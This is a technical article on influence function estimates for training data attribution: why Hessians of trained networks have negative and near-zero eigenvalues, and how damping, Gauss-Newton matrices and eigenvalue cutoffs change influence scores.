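# Damping, Negative Curvature and Regularization in Influence Function Estimates

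## Influence functions and the inverse Hessian they need

An influence function estimates how a fitted model would change if one of its training examples counted for slightly more or slightly less. Statisticians developed the formula in the 1970s and 1980s to find the data points that dominate a regression, sometimes in datasets of only a couple of dozen observations. In machine learning it is used for training data attribution, where the aim is to trace a model's output on a particular input back to the training examples that influenced it. Koh and Liang (2017) applied it to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, and most later work starts from their version.

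The influence function formula contains the inverse of the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss with respect to the model's parameters. For a well-behaved regression, this inverse exists and can be used directly. In a deep network, $H$ usually has some negative eigenvalues and many close to zero, so practitioners alter the matrix before inverting it.

### From one example to a score

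Leave-one-out retraining measures the influence of a training example by removing it, retraining the model on the remaining examples, and recording how much the loss rises on a chosen test input, called the query. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out that doing this for every example in a training set of size $n$ takes $n+1$ complete trainings. Influence functions use calculus to estimate the change in loss without retraining.

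Write $L(z,\theta)$ for the loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on an example $z$, and $J(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i L(z_i,\theta)$ for the average over the training set. Weight decay, the penalty on large weights that many training objectives include, counts as part of $L$. Training ends at the parameters $\theta^\star$ that minimize $J$. Now give one example $z_m$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$, so that the best parameters become

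$$\theta^\star(\epsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\; J(\theta)+\epsilon L(z_m,\theta).$$

At a minimum the gradient vanishes, and this holds for every small $\epsilon$:

$$\nabla J(\theta^\star(\epsilon))+\epsilon\nabla L(z_m,\theta^\star(\epsilon))=0.$$

Differentiate this condition with respect to $\epsilon$ and set $\epsilon=0$. The first term contributes $H$ times the rate at which the parameters move, and the second contributes the gradient of the upweighted example, which we can call $g_m$. Solving for the movement gives

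$$\frac{d\theta^\star}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0}=-H^{-1}g_m.$$

The example moves the parameters in the direction that lowers its own loss, $-g_m$, while the rest of the training data limits how far they move. $H$ measures how strong that limit is in each direction. Koh and Liang describe the same result as a single Newton step, which approximates the training loss by a quadratic around $\theta^\star$ and moves to the minimum of that quadratic.

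The chain rule turns the parameter change into a change in the query's loss. If $g_q$ is the gradient of that loss at $\theta^\star$, upweighting $z_m$ changes it at the rate $-g_q^\top H^{-1}g_m$. Removing $z_m$ amounts to setting $\epsilon=-1/n$, which cancels the minus sign:

$$L(z_q,\theta^\star_{-m})-L(z_q,\theta^\star)\;\approx\;\frac{1}{n}\,g_q^\top H^{-1}g_m .$$

The influence score used below is $g_q^\top H^{-1}g_m$. It omits the factor $1/n$, which is the same for every example and so doesn't affect their ranking. A positive score means that removing the example raises the query loss, so the example was helping, and a negative score means it was hurting. If the measured output is not a loss but, for example, the log-probability of a sentence, its gradient replaces $g_q$.

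Papers differ on whether to keep the minus sign in the influence formula. Koh and Liang keep it, as do Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, so a positive number in their tables means the example is harmful. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) drops it. The choice makes no substantive difference, but a reader who compares scores across papers has to check the sign each time.

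Computing $H^{-1}$ explicitly is impractical for large networks. With $p$ parameters and $n$ training examples, the matrix has $p^2$ entries, and forming and inverting the Hessian takes on the order of $np^2+p^3$ operations. Instead, one computes the vector $H^{-1}g_q$, an inverse Hessian-vector product, once for each query and takes its dot product with the gradient of every training example. Any change to $H$ therefore affects all the scores for a query through this one vector.

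### What the derivation assumes

The derivation assumes that the loss is twice differentiable, that the parameters are at a point where the gradient of $J$ is zero, and that the Hessian is positive definite, meaning all its eigenvalues are positive. Logistic regression with weight decay satisfies all three conditions. Koh and Liang tested the formula on such a model with 7,840 parameters, trained on 55,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST. They picked a test image that the model misclassified, found the 500 training images whose scores were largest in absolute value, and retrained the model with each of those images removed in turn. The predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual changes.

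Smoothness is the easiest assumption to work around. A linear support vector machine uses the hinge loss, which has a kink, and the second derivative on either side of the kink doesn't depend on how close an example is to it. When Koh and Liang applied the formula anyway, it considerably overestimated the changes. They then computed the scores with a close, smooth approximation of the hinge, and these scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual effect of retraining.

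The derivation drops a term that is zero only if the gradient $\nabla J$ vanishes at the trained parameters. If training stopped early, $\nabla J$ is not zero, and a Newton step from that point would include further learning that has nothing to do with $z_m$. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) observe in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that leave-one-out retraining has the same problem, since much of the change it records in an unconverged network comes from the longer training. They regard this part of the mismatch between influence scores and retraining as a problem with the benchmark more than with the scores, which seems right if the aim is to learn what the example did.

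The most important assumption is that $H$ is positive definite, which guarantees that $H^{-1}$ exists and that $\theta^\star$ is at least a local minimum. This assumption can fail when a network has more parameters than the data can determine, because many parameter settings then fit equally well and $H$ can be singular. It can also fail when training stops before convergence, because $H$ may have negative eigenvalues away from an optimum. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), which applied the method to language models of up to 52 billion parameters, treats these as the two conceptual problems with the classical formula.

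Koh and Liang trained a convolutional network of 2,616 parameters on a tenth of MNIST for 500,000 iterations. They found that it had not converged and that the Hessian $H$ was not positive definite, so they added 0.01 to every eigenvalue before inverting. For the 100 most influential training images, the predicted and actual changes in loss still had a correlation of 0.86. This is encouraging, but they measured the actual changes by continuing from the trained weights for 30,000 steps rather than retraining from random weights. The comparison therefore stayed near the original parameters, where a local approximation is most likely to be accurate.

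### The score, direction by direction

Along most straight lines away from $\theta^\star$, the gradient of the loss soon points partly off the line, but along an eigenvector of $H$ it stays on the line to leading order. The eigenvector's eigenvalue $\sigma$ is the curvature in that direction, so moving a distance $t$ along it changes the average training loss by about $\frac{1}{2}\sigma t^2$. The loss rises steeply if $\sigma$ is large, stays nearly flat if $\sigma$ is near zero, and falls in both directions if $\sigma$ is negative.

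Because $H$ is symmetric, it has a full set of eigenvectors $u_1,\dots,u_p$ at right angles to one another, and inverting $H$ just replaces each $\sigma_k$ by $1/\sigma_k$. The score then splits into one term for each direction:

$$g_q^\top H^{-1}g_m=\sum_{k=1}^{p}\frac{(u_k^\top g_q)\,(u_k^\top g_m)}{\sigma_k}.$$

The numerator is the query gradient's component along $u_k$ times the training gradient's component along $u_k$. It is positive when the two components have the same sign, in which case a step along $u_k$ that helps the training example also helps the query. The denominator determines how much this agreement contributes to the score. As *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) notes, similar gradients yield a larger score when they lie along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues.

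This weighting reflects what Koh and Liang call the "resistance" of the other training points. Thousands of examples hold the parameters in place in a stiff direction, so removing one hardly matters, but few examples constrain them in a flat direction, and removing one can move them a long way. When Koh and Liang dropped $H^{-1}$ from the formula in a task of distinguishing the digit 1 from the digit 7, every training image with the same label as the query came out as helpful, although many were harmful.

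The same division by $\sigma_k$ is where the formula fails. Take a toy model with two directions, the first with curvature 2. Let the query gradient have components 1 and 0.1, let example A have components 4 and 0.01, and let example B have components 1 and 0.04. Only the curvature of the second direction varies:

| Curvature of the second direction | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
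| 0.001 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| −0.001 | 1.0 | −3.5 |

Between the top two rows, the curvature in one direction changes by less than 0.01, far less than the curvature of 2 in the other direction, but B still overtakes A. A term with $\sigma$ near zero can dominate the sum even when both gradients have only small components in that direction. This large term would be correct if the loss were exactly quadratic, but in a network it predicts a parameter change so large that the quadratic approximation probably fails well before the end of it. Inverting a tiny $\sigma$ also magnifies any error in its estimate.

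The bottom row shows the other failure. B goes from being the most helpful example to a harmful one, though neither its gradient nor the query's has changed. When $\sigma$ is negative, $\theta^\star$ is a maximum of the loss along that direction instead of a minimum. The derivation only requires the gradient to be zero, so it follows this maximum as the weight of the example changes. Upweighting an example moves the maximum towards higher loss on that example, whereas gradient descent would move the parameters in the opposite direction. One symptom that is easy to check is the sign of an example's score on itself. This self-influence is a sum of squares, each divided by an eigenvalue of $H$, so with a positive definite $H$ it cannot be negative, and removing an example should raise the loss on it. An indefinite $H$, one with eigenvalues of both signs, can make self-influence negative, which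 implies that removing the example from training would lower the model's loss on it.

Practitioners use three main fixes. The first, damping, adds a positive number $\lambda$ to every eigenvalue before inverting. The second replaces the Hessian $H$ with the Gauss-Newton matrix, a part of $H$ that has no negative eigenvalues for the usual losses. The third, an eigenvalue cutoff, drops the terms whose eigenvalue $\sigma$ is too small, and stopping an iterative solver early has a related effect. Most current methods combine at least two of these.

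### Two yardsticks for a repaired score

Each repair changes the influence estimates, so judging them requires a reference from outside the formula. Leave-one-out retraining is the obvious candidate because it gives the quantity that the formula approximates, but it is noisy for deep networks. Two training runs on identical data, with different initial weights and batch orders, can produce predictions on a query that differ by more than removing one example would ever change them. Averaging over repeated runs reduces this noise slowly, since halving the error takes four times as many runs.

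Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, proposed a test that removes many examples at once, so that the effect has a chance to stand out from the noise. Draw $M$ random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_M$ of the training set, each containing the same fraction of it, and train a model on each. For every subset, add up the influence scores of the examples it contains; the sum is the method's prediction for that subset. The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, is the rank correlation between predictions and outcomes across the subsets,

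$$\mathrm{LDS}(q)=\rho\Big(\big\{-L(z_q,\theta^\star(S_j))\big\}_{j=1}^{M},\ \big\{\textstyle\sum_{i\in S_j} g_q^\top H^{-1}g_i\big\}_{j=1}^{M}\Big),$$

which one then averages over many queries. Here $\rho$ is Spearman's correlation, which compares only the order of two lists and runs from −1 to 1. The minus sign before the loss follows from the convention above: a subset full of helpful examples has a large sum and should leave the query with a *low* loss.

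Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, call LDS a standard metric for attribution methods. It still requires a lot of compute. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) used 100 subsets and trained several models on each with different random seeds, because a single run is too noisy to show a subset's average effect. Averaging over a few seeds leaves some noise, which pulls the correlation towards zero. According to Vary and colleagues, with $R$ seeds per subset, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation shrinks by the factor $1/\sqrt{1+r/R}$, where $r$ is the variance of the retraining noise divided by the variance of the real differences between subsets. They estimate a median $r$ of 3.43 for an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and 0.19 for the language model BERT on a question-answering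 task. With the usual five seeds, even perfect predictions would reach only about 0.77 at the first value and 0.98 at the second. It is therefore hard to tell whether an LDS of 0.5 on one task is better than 0.4 on another, although comparing two damping strengths on the same retrained models remains fair.

LDS also assumes that the effects of single examples add up, which they often do not. The survey reports that the summed scores of a coherent group of examples tend to understate the effect of removing the whole group, though they rank such groups well. LDS is a rank correlation, and rank correlations ignore size, as *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out. A repair that shrank every score tenfold would therefore not change LDS.

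Within those limits, LDS can show whether the terms with small eigenvalues are worth keeping. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) used classifiers trained on MNIST and on FashionMNIST, a similar set of clothing images, with $\lambda$ set at only $10^{-4}$, and sorted the directions in parameter space by an approximate eigenvalue. LDS rose substantially as the solver made progress in the directions of low curvature. The experiments used a Gauss-Newton matrix, so the finding concerns flat directions and not negative ones. In these two settings, the directions that make the formula fragile also provided a good part of its ability to predict the effects of retraining, and a repair that removed them entirely would have lost that.

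## Why trained networks have negative Hessian eigenvalues

In a training loss, the network maps parameters to outputs, and the loss function maps those outputs to a penalty. For squared error and cross-entropy, the penalty is convex in the outputs, so it never curves downward as they change. Any downward curvature in the parameters must therefore come from the network. The chain rule splits $H$ into two matrices, only one of which can have negative eigenvalues.

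### The split H = G + R

Let $f(x,\theta)$ be the network's vector of outputs on an input $x$, with components $f_1,\dots,f_K$. In a classifier these are the logits, the raw scores that the softmax function converts into probabilities. Let $\ell(f,y)$ be the loss when the outputs are $f$ and the label is $y$, and leave weight decay aside for now. The gradient of the loss on example $i$ is $D_i^\top\nabla_f\ell_i$, where $D_i$ is the matrix of first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. Both factors depend on $\theta$, so a second differentiation gives two terms. Averaging over the training set,

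$$H=\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_i D_i^\top B_i D_i}_{G}\;+\;\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_i\sum_{a=1}^{K} e_{ia}\,\nabla^2 f_a(x_i,\theta)}_{R}.$$

Here $B_i$ holds the second derivatives of $\ell$ with respect to the outputs, and $e_{ia}$ is the first derivative of $\ell$ with respect to output $a$. $G$ is the Gauss-Newton matrix, and $R$ is the residual term. If the outputs were linear in the parameters, $\nabla^2 f_a$ would be zero and $G$ would be the whole Hessian. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Arjevani, 2026) gives the split in this form for networks with several outputs.

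For the squared error $\frac12\|f-y\|^2$, $B_i$ is the identity matrix and $e_i=f-y$. For softmax cross-entropy with predicted probabilities $\pi$, $e_{ia}$ is $\pi_a-1$ for the correct class and $\pi_a$ for every other class, while $B_i=\mathrm{diag}(\pi)-\pi\pi^\top$. In both cases $e_i$ is the difference between the network's prediction and the label, so $R$ is the curvature of the network function weighted by the remaining errors.

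To see that $G$ has no negative eigenvalues, take any direction $v$ in parameter space and let $u_i=D_iv$ be the first-order change it makes to the outputs on example $i$. Then $v^\top Gv$ is the average of $u_i^\top B_iu_i$. With squared error each of these terms is a sum of squares. With softmax cross-entropy each one is

$$\sum_a\pi_a u_{ia}^2-\Big(\sum_a\pi_a u_{ia}\Big)^2,$$

which is the variance of the numbers $u_{ia}$ under the probabilities $\pi_a$, and a variance cannot be negative.

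Now suppose that $v$ is a unit eigenvector of $H$ with a negative eigenvalue $\sigma$. Since $v^\top Gv\ge 0$, we have $v^\top Rv=\sigma-v^\top Gv\le\sigma$, so $R$ curves downward along $v$ at least as steeply as $H$ does. Every negative eigenvalue of $H$ therefore comes from $R$, and $G$ can only offset it.

In many networks, $R$ must have some negative eigenvalues. In a plain feedforward network of ReLU units, which pass positive inputs on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero, each output is a piecewise linear function of any single weight when the others are fixed. The diagonal entries of $\nabla^2f_a$ are therefore zero almost everywhere, and so are those of $R$, so the eigenvalues of $R$ add up to zero. Unless $R$ is zero, some of them are negative.

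### A network with two weights

A network with two weights and one training example is enough to show all this. Let its output be $w_1w_2$ and its loss $\frac12(w_1w_2-y)^2$, and write $e=w_1w_2-y$ for the output error. The first derivatives of the output are $w_2$ and $w_1$, and its only nonzero second derivative is the mixed one, which equals 1. Hence

$$G=\begin{pmatrix}w_2^2&w_1w_2\\w_1w_2&w_1^2\end{pmatrix},\qquad R=e\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

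The eigenvalues of $R$ are $e$ and $-e$, so one of them is negative whenever the error is nonzero. When the two weights are equal, $G$, $R$ and $H$ have the same eigenvectors. Along the first, the weights change by equal amounts, and along the second, they change by opposite amounts. The table gives the eigenvalues in that order.

| Weights | Target $y$ | Error $e$ | $G$ | $R$ | $H$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
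| 1, 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2, 0 | 0.1, −0.1 | 2.1, −0.1 |
| 1, 1 | 1.1 | −0.1 | 2, 0 | −0.1, 0.1 | 1.9, 0.1 |
| 0, 0 | 1 | −1 | 0, 0 | −1, 1 | −1, 1 |

In the top row, raising $w_1$ by $s$ and lowering $w_2$ by $s$ changes the output from 1 to $1-s^2$. This change has no first-order term, so $G$ has a zero eigenvalue in this direction. But the output started above the target of 0.9, so the second-order drop reduces the loss from 0.005 to zero at $s\approx0.32$, after which the loss rises again. The eigenvalue of −0.1 describes the loss only near $s=0$.

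The middle row has the same weights, but the target is on the other side of the network's output. $R$ still has an eigenvalue of −0.1, but it now belongs to the direction in which $G$ contributes 2, so all the eigenvalues of $H$ are positive. A negative eigenvalue in $R$ is therefore necessary for one in $H$ but not sufficient. In a large network, $G$ is close to zero in most directions, so even a small $R$ can push some eigenvalues of $H$ below zero.

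At the origin, the gradient is zero although the loss is 0.5, so gradient descent started exactly there would never move. $G$ is also zero, so $R$ is the entire Hessian. Increasing or decreasing both weights by the same amount makes the output positive and lowers the loss. Changing them by opposite amounts makes the output negative and raises the loss, so the origin is a saddle point.

For least-squares problems, the size of the errors limits how negative the eigenvalues can get. The review *Stochastic and Noisy Oracles in Smooth Continuous Optimization* (2026) shows that if the second-derivative matrix of each residual has norm at most $L_r$, then $G$ differs from $H$ by at most $L_r$ times the sum of the absolute residuals. In the top row of the table, this bound is 0.1, which equals the magnitude of the negative eigenvalue. Better fits shrink $R$ but need not eliminate the negative eigenvalues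 of $H$. For example, moving the target in the top row from 0.9 to 0.999 leaves an eigenvalue of −0.001. *Gauss-Newton Accuracy and Indefinite Hessians* (2026) proves a general result of this kind by constructing low-loss points where the full Hessian is negative along a direction that leaves the residuals unchanged to first order, and positive along every direction perpendicular to all such directions.

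### Why a local minimum has none

Where the gradient is zero, a negative Hessian eigenvalue means that the loss falls in both directions along its eigenvector, so the point cannot be a local minimum. If a trained network has a negative eigenvalue that isn't due to numerical error, either training stopped somewhere other than a local minimum, or the Hessian is of a different objective from the one used in training.

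Training usually stops somewhere other than a minimum, because practitioners end it when the loss or test accuracy has stopped improving noticeably, which can happen long before the gradient reaches zero. In the top row of the table, the gradient is 0.1 for each weight, so gradient descent would still change the weights. With cross-entropy, there may be no minimum to reach, because once a network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its logits always lowers the loss further.

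The second explanation often involves weight decay. A penalty of $\frac{\mu}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ adds $\mu$ to every eigenvalue of the Hessian. In the two-weight example with $y=1$, setting $\mu=1.5$ makes the origin a true minimum, with eigenvalues 0.5 and 2.5. Without the penalty, the Hessian at the same point has eigenvalues −1 and 1. Leaving out the penalty lowers each eigenvalue by only $\mu$, so at a true minimum of the penalized loss, a coefficient of $10^{-4}$ could account only for eigenvalues between $-10^{-4}$ and zero. Arjevani also notes that regularization can make the trained objective differ from the expected loss over the data distribution. A Hessian computed on data that the model never trained on also differs from the Hessian of the trained objective, and the size of the weight decay does not limit that difference.

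Many eigenvalues are so close to zero that numerical error can flip their computed sign. *Loss Landscape Features That Make Adam Stall* (2026) therefore counts an eigenvalue as negative only if it is below −0.001 times the largest eigenvalue. Counts of negative eigenvalues without such a threshold are hard to interpret.

### Early measurements on image classifiers

Most discussions of negative curvature cite measurements from 2017 to 2019 on image classifiers, most of them tiny by present standards. In *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017) used networks small enough to compute every Hessian eigenvalue. They trained four fully connected networks, with 10, 30, 50 and 70 units per hidden layer, on the same 1,000 MNIST images. They also trained a small convolutional network on 1,000 MNIST images, once with batches of 10 and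 once with batches of 512. They continued training well after the loss had stopped falling noticeably. Negative eigenvalues remained in every case, but they were orders of magnitude smaller than the large positive ones. Larger networks had the same number of large positive eigenvalues and the same proportion of negative ones.

Sagun and colleagues conclude that training had not yet found a local minimum and might need an extremely long time to do so. They also treat the small negative eigenvalues as a sign that the second term of the split is small overall, unless its contribution is lopsided. This inference is weaker than it looks, because $G$ can offset negative curvature in $R$, as it does in the middle row of the table. The inference holds in the flat directions, where $G$ is near zero and offsets very little. For classification, they count the softmax as part of the network, so the first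 term of their split is the empirical Fisher (the average outer product of the per-example gradients) and their second term isn't exactly the $R$ defined above.

Alain, Le Roux and Manzagol (2019), in *Negative eigenvalues of the Hessian in deep neural networks*, studied how the loss changes along directions of negative curvature. They trained a 3.3-million-parameter version of LeNet, an early convolutional design, on MNIST. Computing every eigenvalue was infeasible at this size, so they computed only the most extreme ones on a fixed subset of the training data. Again, the largest positive eigenvalues were much larger in magnitude than the negative ones.

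The direction of greatest positive curvature kept a high curvature for thousands of training steps, while the most negative direction at step 2,500 had positive curvature at many other steps. Alain and colleagues also compared the true loss with its quadratic approximation, moving along each eigenvector by a multiple of the gradient's component in that direction. The approximation stayed acceptable along the most positive direction even when the multiple was 1, but became inaccurate along the most negative direction when the multiple exceeded 0.05.

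They then searched for the multiple that lowered the loss most. For positive eigenvalues it was close to $1/\sigma$, as it would be for an exact quadratic. For negative eigenvalues it had no clear relation to $\sigma$, and $1/|\sigma|$ did no better. An influence score weights each direction by the same factor $1/\sigma$. The search somewhat supports that factor where the curvature is positive but not where it is negative, though it covered only one network on one easy dataset. The loss reduction available along a negative direction was larger than along a typical positive one and didn't shrink as training went on, which suggests that the optimizer was making little use of it. This may help explain why negative curvature survives training.

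*An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* (Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao, 2019) measured the spectrum of larger models using stochastic Lanczos quadrature, which repeatedly multiplies random vectors by $H$ and reconstructs a smoothed histogram of the eigenvalues from the results. On a network with 15,910 parameters, the estimate agreed very closely with the exact spectrum. In residual networks, a family of deep convolutional classifiers, large negative eigenvalues dominated the spectrum at initialization and disappeared within the first 1% of training steps.

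The share of negative curvature left at the end of training depended on the dataset. For ResNet-18 on ImageNet, the absolute values of the negative eigenvalues added up to 0.434 in the normalization of Ghorbani and colleagues, nearly as much as the 0.449 for the positive ones. The sums of squares, which give large eigenvalues more weight, were 0.025 for the negative eigenvalues and 0.036 for the positive ones. On CIFAR-10 the sums of squares were 0.025 and 0.179, so the positive eigenvalues dominated, as in the small experiments.

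Their explanation is that a network can fit MNIST and CIFAR-10 perfectly, whereas even a much larger model than theirs would not reach zero loss on ImageNet. They suspect that the earlier finding of negligible negative eigenvalues was an artifact of tiny datasets. This agrees with the split of the Hessian, since $R$ can be larger when errors remain. But the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 runs differ in more than their final loss, so the comparison alone cannot show that the remaining loss causes the negative eigenvalues.

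Wei and Schwab (2019), in *How Noise Affects the Hessian Spectrum in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, came closer to isolating the effect of the loss by varying it while keeping the network and data fixed. They trained a network with one hidden layer and 6,220 parameters on 500 MNIST images. They used label smoothing, which sets the target for the correct class slightly below 1, to ensure that a minimum existed. They reached a minimum after 10,000 epochs of gradient descent, then continued training with batch sizes from 5 to 250 and learning rates from 0.001 to 0.1. The noisier settings kept the parameters fluctuating at a higher loss.

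Across these runs, the sum of the negative eigenvalues was nearly linear in the training loss, with a slope of −40.07 and an intercept of practically zero, so a loss of 0.001 went with a sum of about −0.04. Wei and Schwab had predicted this by picturing the loss as a long valley with a flat floor and walls whose steepness varies along its length. On the floor, the curvature along the valley is zero. Partway up a wall, a step along the valley can lead to a place where the wall is less steep and the loss is lower. The resulting negative curvature grows with the square of the sideways distance from the floor, as the loss does.

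The direction of this result probably generalizes better than the straight line. The valley in their model is straight, but the valley floor in the two-weight network is the curve $w_1w_2=y$. Cutting that network's error from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the loss a hundredfold, from 0.005 to 0.00005, but shrinks the negative eigenvalue only tenfold, from −0.1 to about −0.01. Negative curvature can therefore fade much more slowly than the loss when the valley floor is curved.

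### Large language models

A language model cannot bring its output errors to zero, because different words can follow the same context, but this doesn't by itself make $R$ large. Suppose that a model's probabilities after some context match the true frequencies of the next word. The error for each word is then sometimes positive and sometimes negative. It averages to zero over many occurrences, and so does its contribution to $R$, even though the loss stays well above zero. $R$ therefore comes from systematic errors and from whatever fails to cancel in a finite sample.

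*Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, February 2026) estimates Hessian spectra for models far larger than those in the earlier work. Granziol and Juarev approximate the product of $H$ with a vector by computing the gradient at two slightly shifted parameter settings and dividing the difference between the gradients by the distance between the settings. This works while the model's parameters stay spread over many processors. They then use the same Lanczos method as Ghorbani and colleagues.

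The largest model they tested is OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion parameters, which they evaluated on 64-token sequences from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. They report "extremely large negative eigenvalues" but give no values. They interpret this as a sign that the model has not memorized the text, since its loss on the text would still fall steeply if its parameters moved in certain directions.

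If the estimate is right, the small negative eigenvalues in the MNIST experiments are a poor guide to the negative eigenvalues a large language model can have. But Granziol and Juarev call the plot only indicative, because they don't know how OpenAI trained the model or on what data. Training almost certainly didn't minimize the loss on short pieces of Wikipedia text, and the Hessian of a different objective can have negative eigenvalues even if training converged perfectly.

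The numerical evidence is also thin. The spectrum comes from 10 Lanczos steps, and memory limits ruled out re-orthogonalization, the usual safeguard against spurious duplicate eigenvalues. Granziol and Juarev argue that so few steps leave little room for such artifacts. To compute the two gradients, they shifted the parameters by $10^{-4}$ to either side of the trained values. In their tests on Pythia-160M, a much smaller language model, shifts of $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$ gave a clear spectrum, but a shift of $10^{-5}$ gave one that resembled the spectrum of a random matrix. The shift used for the large model is therefore at the lower end of the range that worked for the small one, and random errors in a symmetric matrix are as likely to create negative eigenvalues as positive ones.

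The Pythia runs are better controlled because they used text from the Pile, the models' own training data, with sequences of up to 2,048 tokens and full re-orthogonalization. Using 30 times as much of that text barely changed the spectrum of Pythia-160M, and the spectrum of the larger Pythia-1.4B varied little as the shift to either side went from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$. But for these models the paper discusses only the overall shape and the isolated large eigenvalues. It gives no measure of the negative part, such as the sums that Ghorbani and colleagues computed for ImageNet, so how much negative curvature a language model has on its own training data remains an open question.

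## Why most Hessian eigenvalues are close to zero

Most Hessian eigenvalues of a trained network, whether negative or positive, are tiny compared with the largest ones. When the residual term $R$ is small, this is mainly because most eigenvalues of the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ are close to zero. An eigenvalue of $G$ is close to zero when a step along its eigenvector hardly changes the network's predictions on the training data, and a large network has many such directions, for several reasons.

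### Counting examples and outputs

Each training example contributes the matrix $D_i^\top B_iD_i$ to $G$. Since $B_i$ has only $K$ rows and columns, one for each output, no example can add more than $K$ to the rank. With $n$ examples and $p$ parameters,

$$\mathrm{rank}(G)\le\min(p,\,nK),$$

so at least $p-nK$ eigenvalues are exactly zero whenever that number is positive. Sagun and colleagues give this argument for networks with one output. For softmax cross-entropy, $nK$ drops to $n(K-1)$, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

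An earlier note, *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning: Singularity and Beyond* by Sagun, Bottou and LeCun (2016), used 1,000 MNIST images and networks with 784 inputs, 10 outputs and a varying number of hidden units. A network with 30 hidden units has 23,860 parameters, but the rank of $G$ is at most 9,000, so at least 14,860 of $G$'s eigenvalues are zero. Adding hidden units only increased the number of eigenvalues at zero.

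On larger datasets the bound often exceeds the number of parameters, so it doesn't guarantee any zero eigenvalues. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in 10 classes, which allows a rank of up to 450,000, so a network with 400,000 parameters could have a $G$ with no zero eigenvalues. But images of the same class tend to have similar output gradients, so their contributions to $G$ overlap. To test this, Sagun and colleagues trained a small ReLU network on inputs drawn from $k$ Gaussian clusters, one per class, for values of $k$ from 2 to 50. The number of large eigenvalues equalled the number of classes.

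These few large eigenvalues, or outliers, depend more on the data than on the size of the network. When Sagun, Bottou and LeCun trained networks of 18 to 434 parameters to separate two clouds of points in the plane, two eigenvalues were clearly larger than the rest, and both grew when the clouds overlapped more.

Papyan (2020), in *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra*, traced the outliers to averages of gradients. He computed the gradient each example would have under every possible label, then averaged these gradients over examples with the same true class and the same hypothetical label. The overall mean accounts for the largest outlier, the class means for the next $K-1$, and the differences between hypothetical labels within each class for another $K(K-1)$. Removing one of these components from the matrix removed the corresponding outliers. Variation among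 individual examples in each group produces the bulk of the spectrum. With 10 classes there are at most 100 outliers, so nearly all the eigenvalues are in the bulk.

### Exact symmetries

Some directions in parameter space are flat whatever the data. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number $\alpha$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $\alpha$ leaves the network's function unchanged. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) explains that each hidden unit has one such free scale.

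Let $v$ be the direction in which the parameters start to move as $\alpha$ changes from 1. The outputs don't change with $\alpha$, so $D_iv=0$ for every input and $Gv=0$. This holds for any parameters, trained or not. For the full Hessian, $v$ is guaranteed to be an eigenvector with eigenvalue zero only where the gradient of the loss is zero.

In the two-weight network with both weights at 1 and the target at 0.9, the Hessian's eigenvalue of −0.1 belongs to such a direction. The symmetry moves the weights along a curve on which $w_1w_2$ is constant, but a straight step in that direction leaves the curve. Because the gradient isn't zero, leaving the curve changes the loss, which in this case decreases. An exact symmetry can therefore produce a negative eigenvalue in a network that hasn't converged.

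Rescaling also changes the size of the other eigenvalues. Changing the weights from $(1,1)$ to $(10,0.1)$ keeps the output at 1 but raises the nonzero eigenvalue of $G$ from 2 to 100.01. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026) makes the same point about two-layer ReLU networks, where rescaling shifts gradient size between the layers and changes the ratio of the largest to the smallest Hessian eigenvalue. Whether a nonzero eigenvalue is close to zero therefore depends partly on how the network's scale is distributed among its layers.

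However, one direction per hidden unit gives only 256 directions in a network with two hidden layers of 128 units, which has several hundred thousand parameters.

### Symmetries that the nonlinearity breaks

A network without nonlinearities has far more symmetries. Its output is $W_2W_1x$, and for any invertible matrix $M$, replacing $W_1$ with $MW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2M^{-1}$ gives the same output, because the output depends on the weights only through the product $W_2W_1$. With 20 inputs, 20 hidden units and 3 outputs, the network has 460 parameters but the product has 60 entries, which leaves 400 flat directions.

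Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann (2021), in *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps*, proved an exact formula for linear networks of any depth with squared error. Let $r$ be the rank of the inputs' second-moment matrix and $q$ the smallest of $r$, $K$ and the hidden widths. If every weight matrix has the largest rank its shape allows, then

$$\mathrm{rank}(G)=q\,(r+K-q).$$

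If no hidden layer is narrow, this equals $rK$, however wide or deep the network is. Singh and colleagues also found that their formulas for linear networks estimated the numerical Hessian rank well in networks with ReLU and hyperbolic tangent units.

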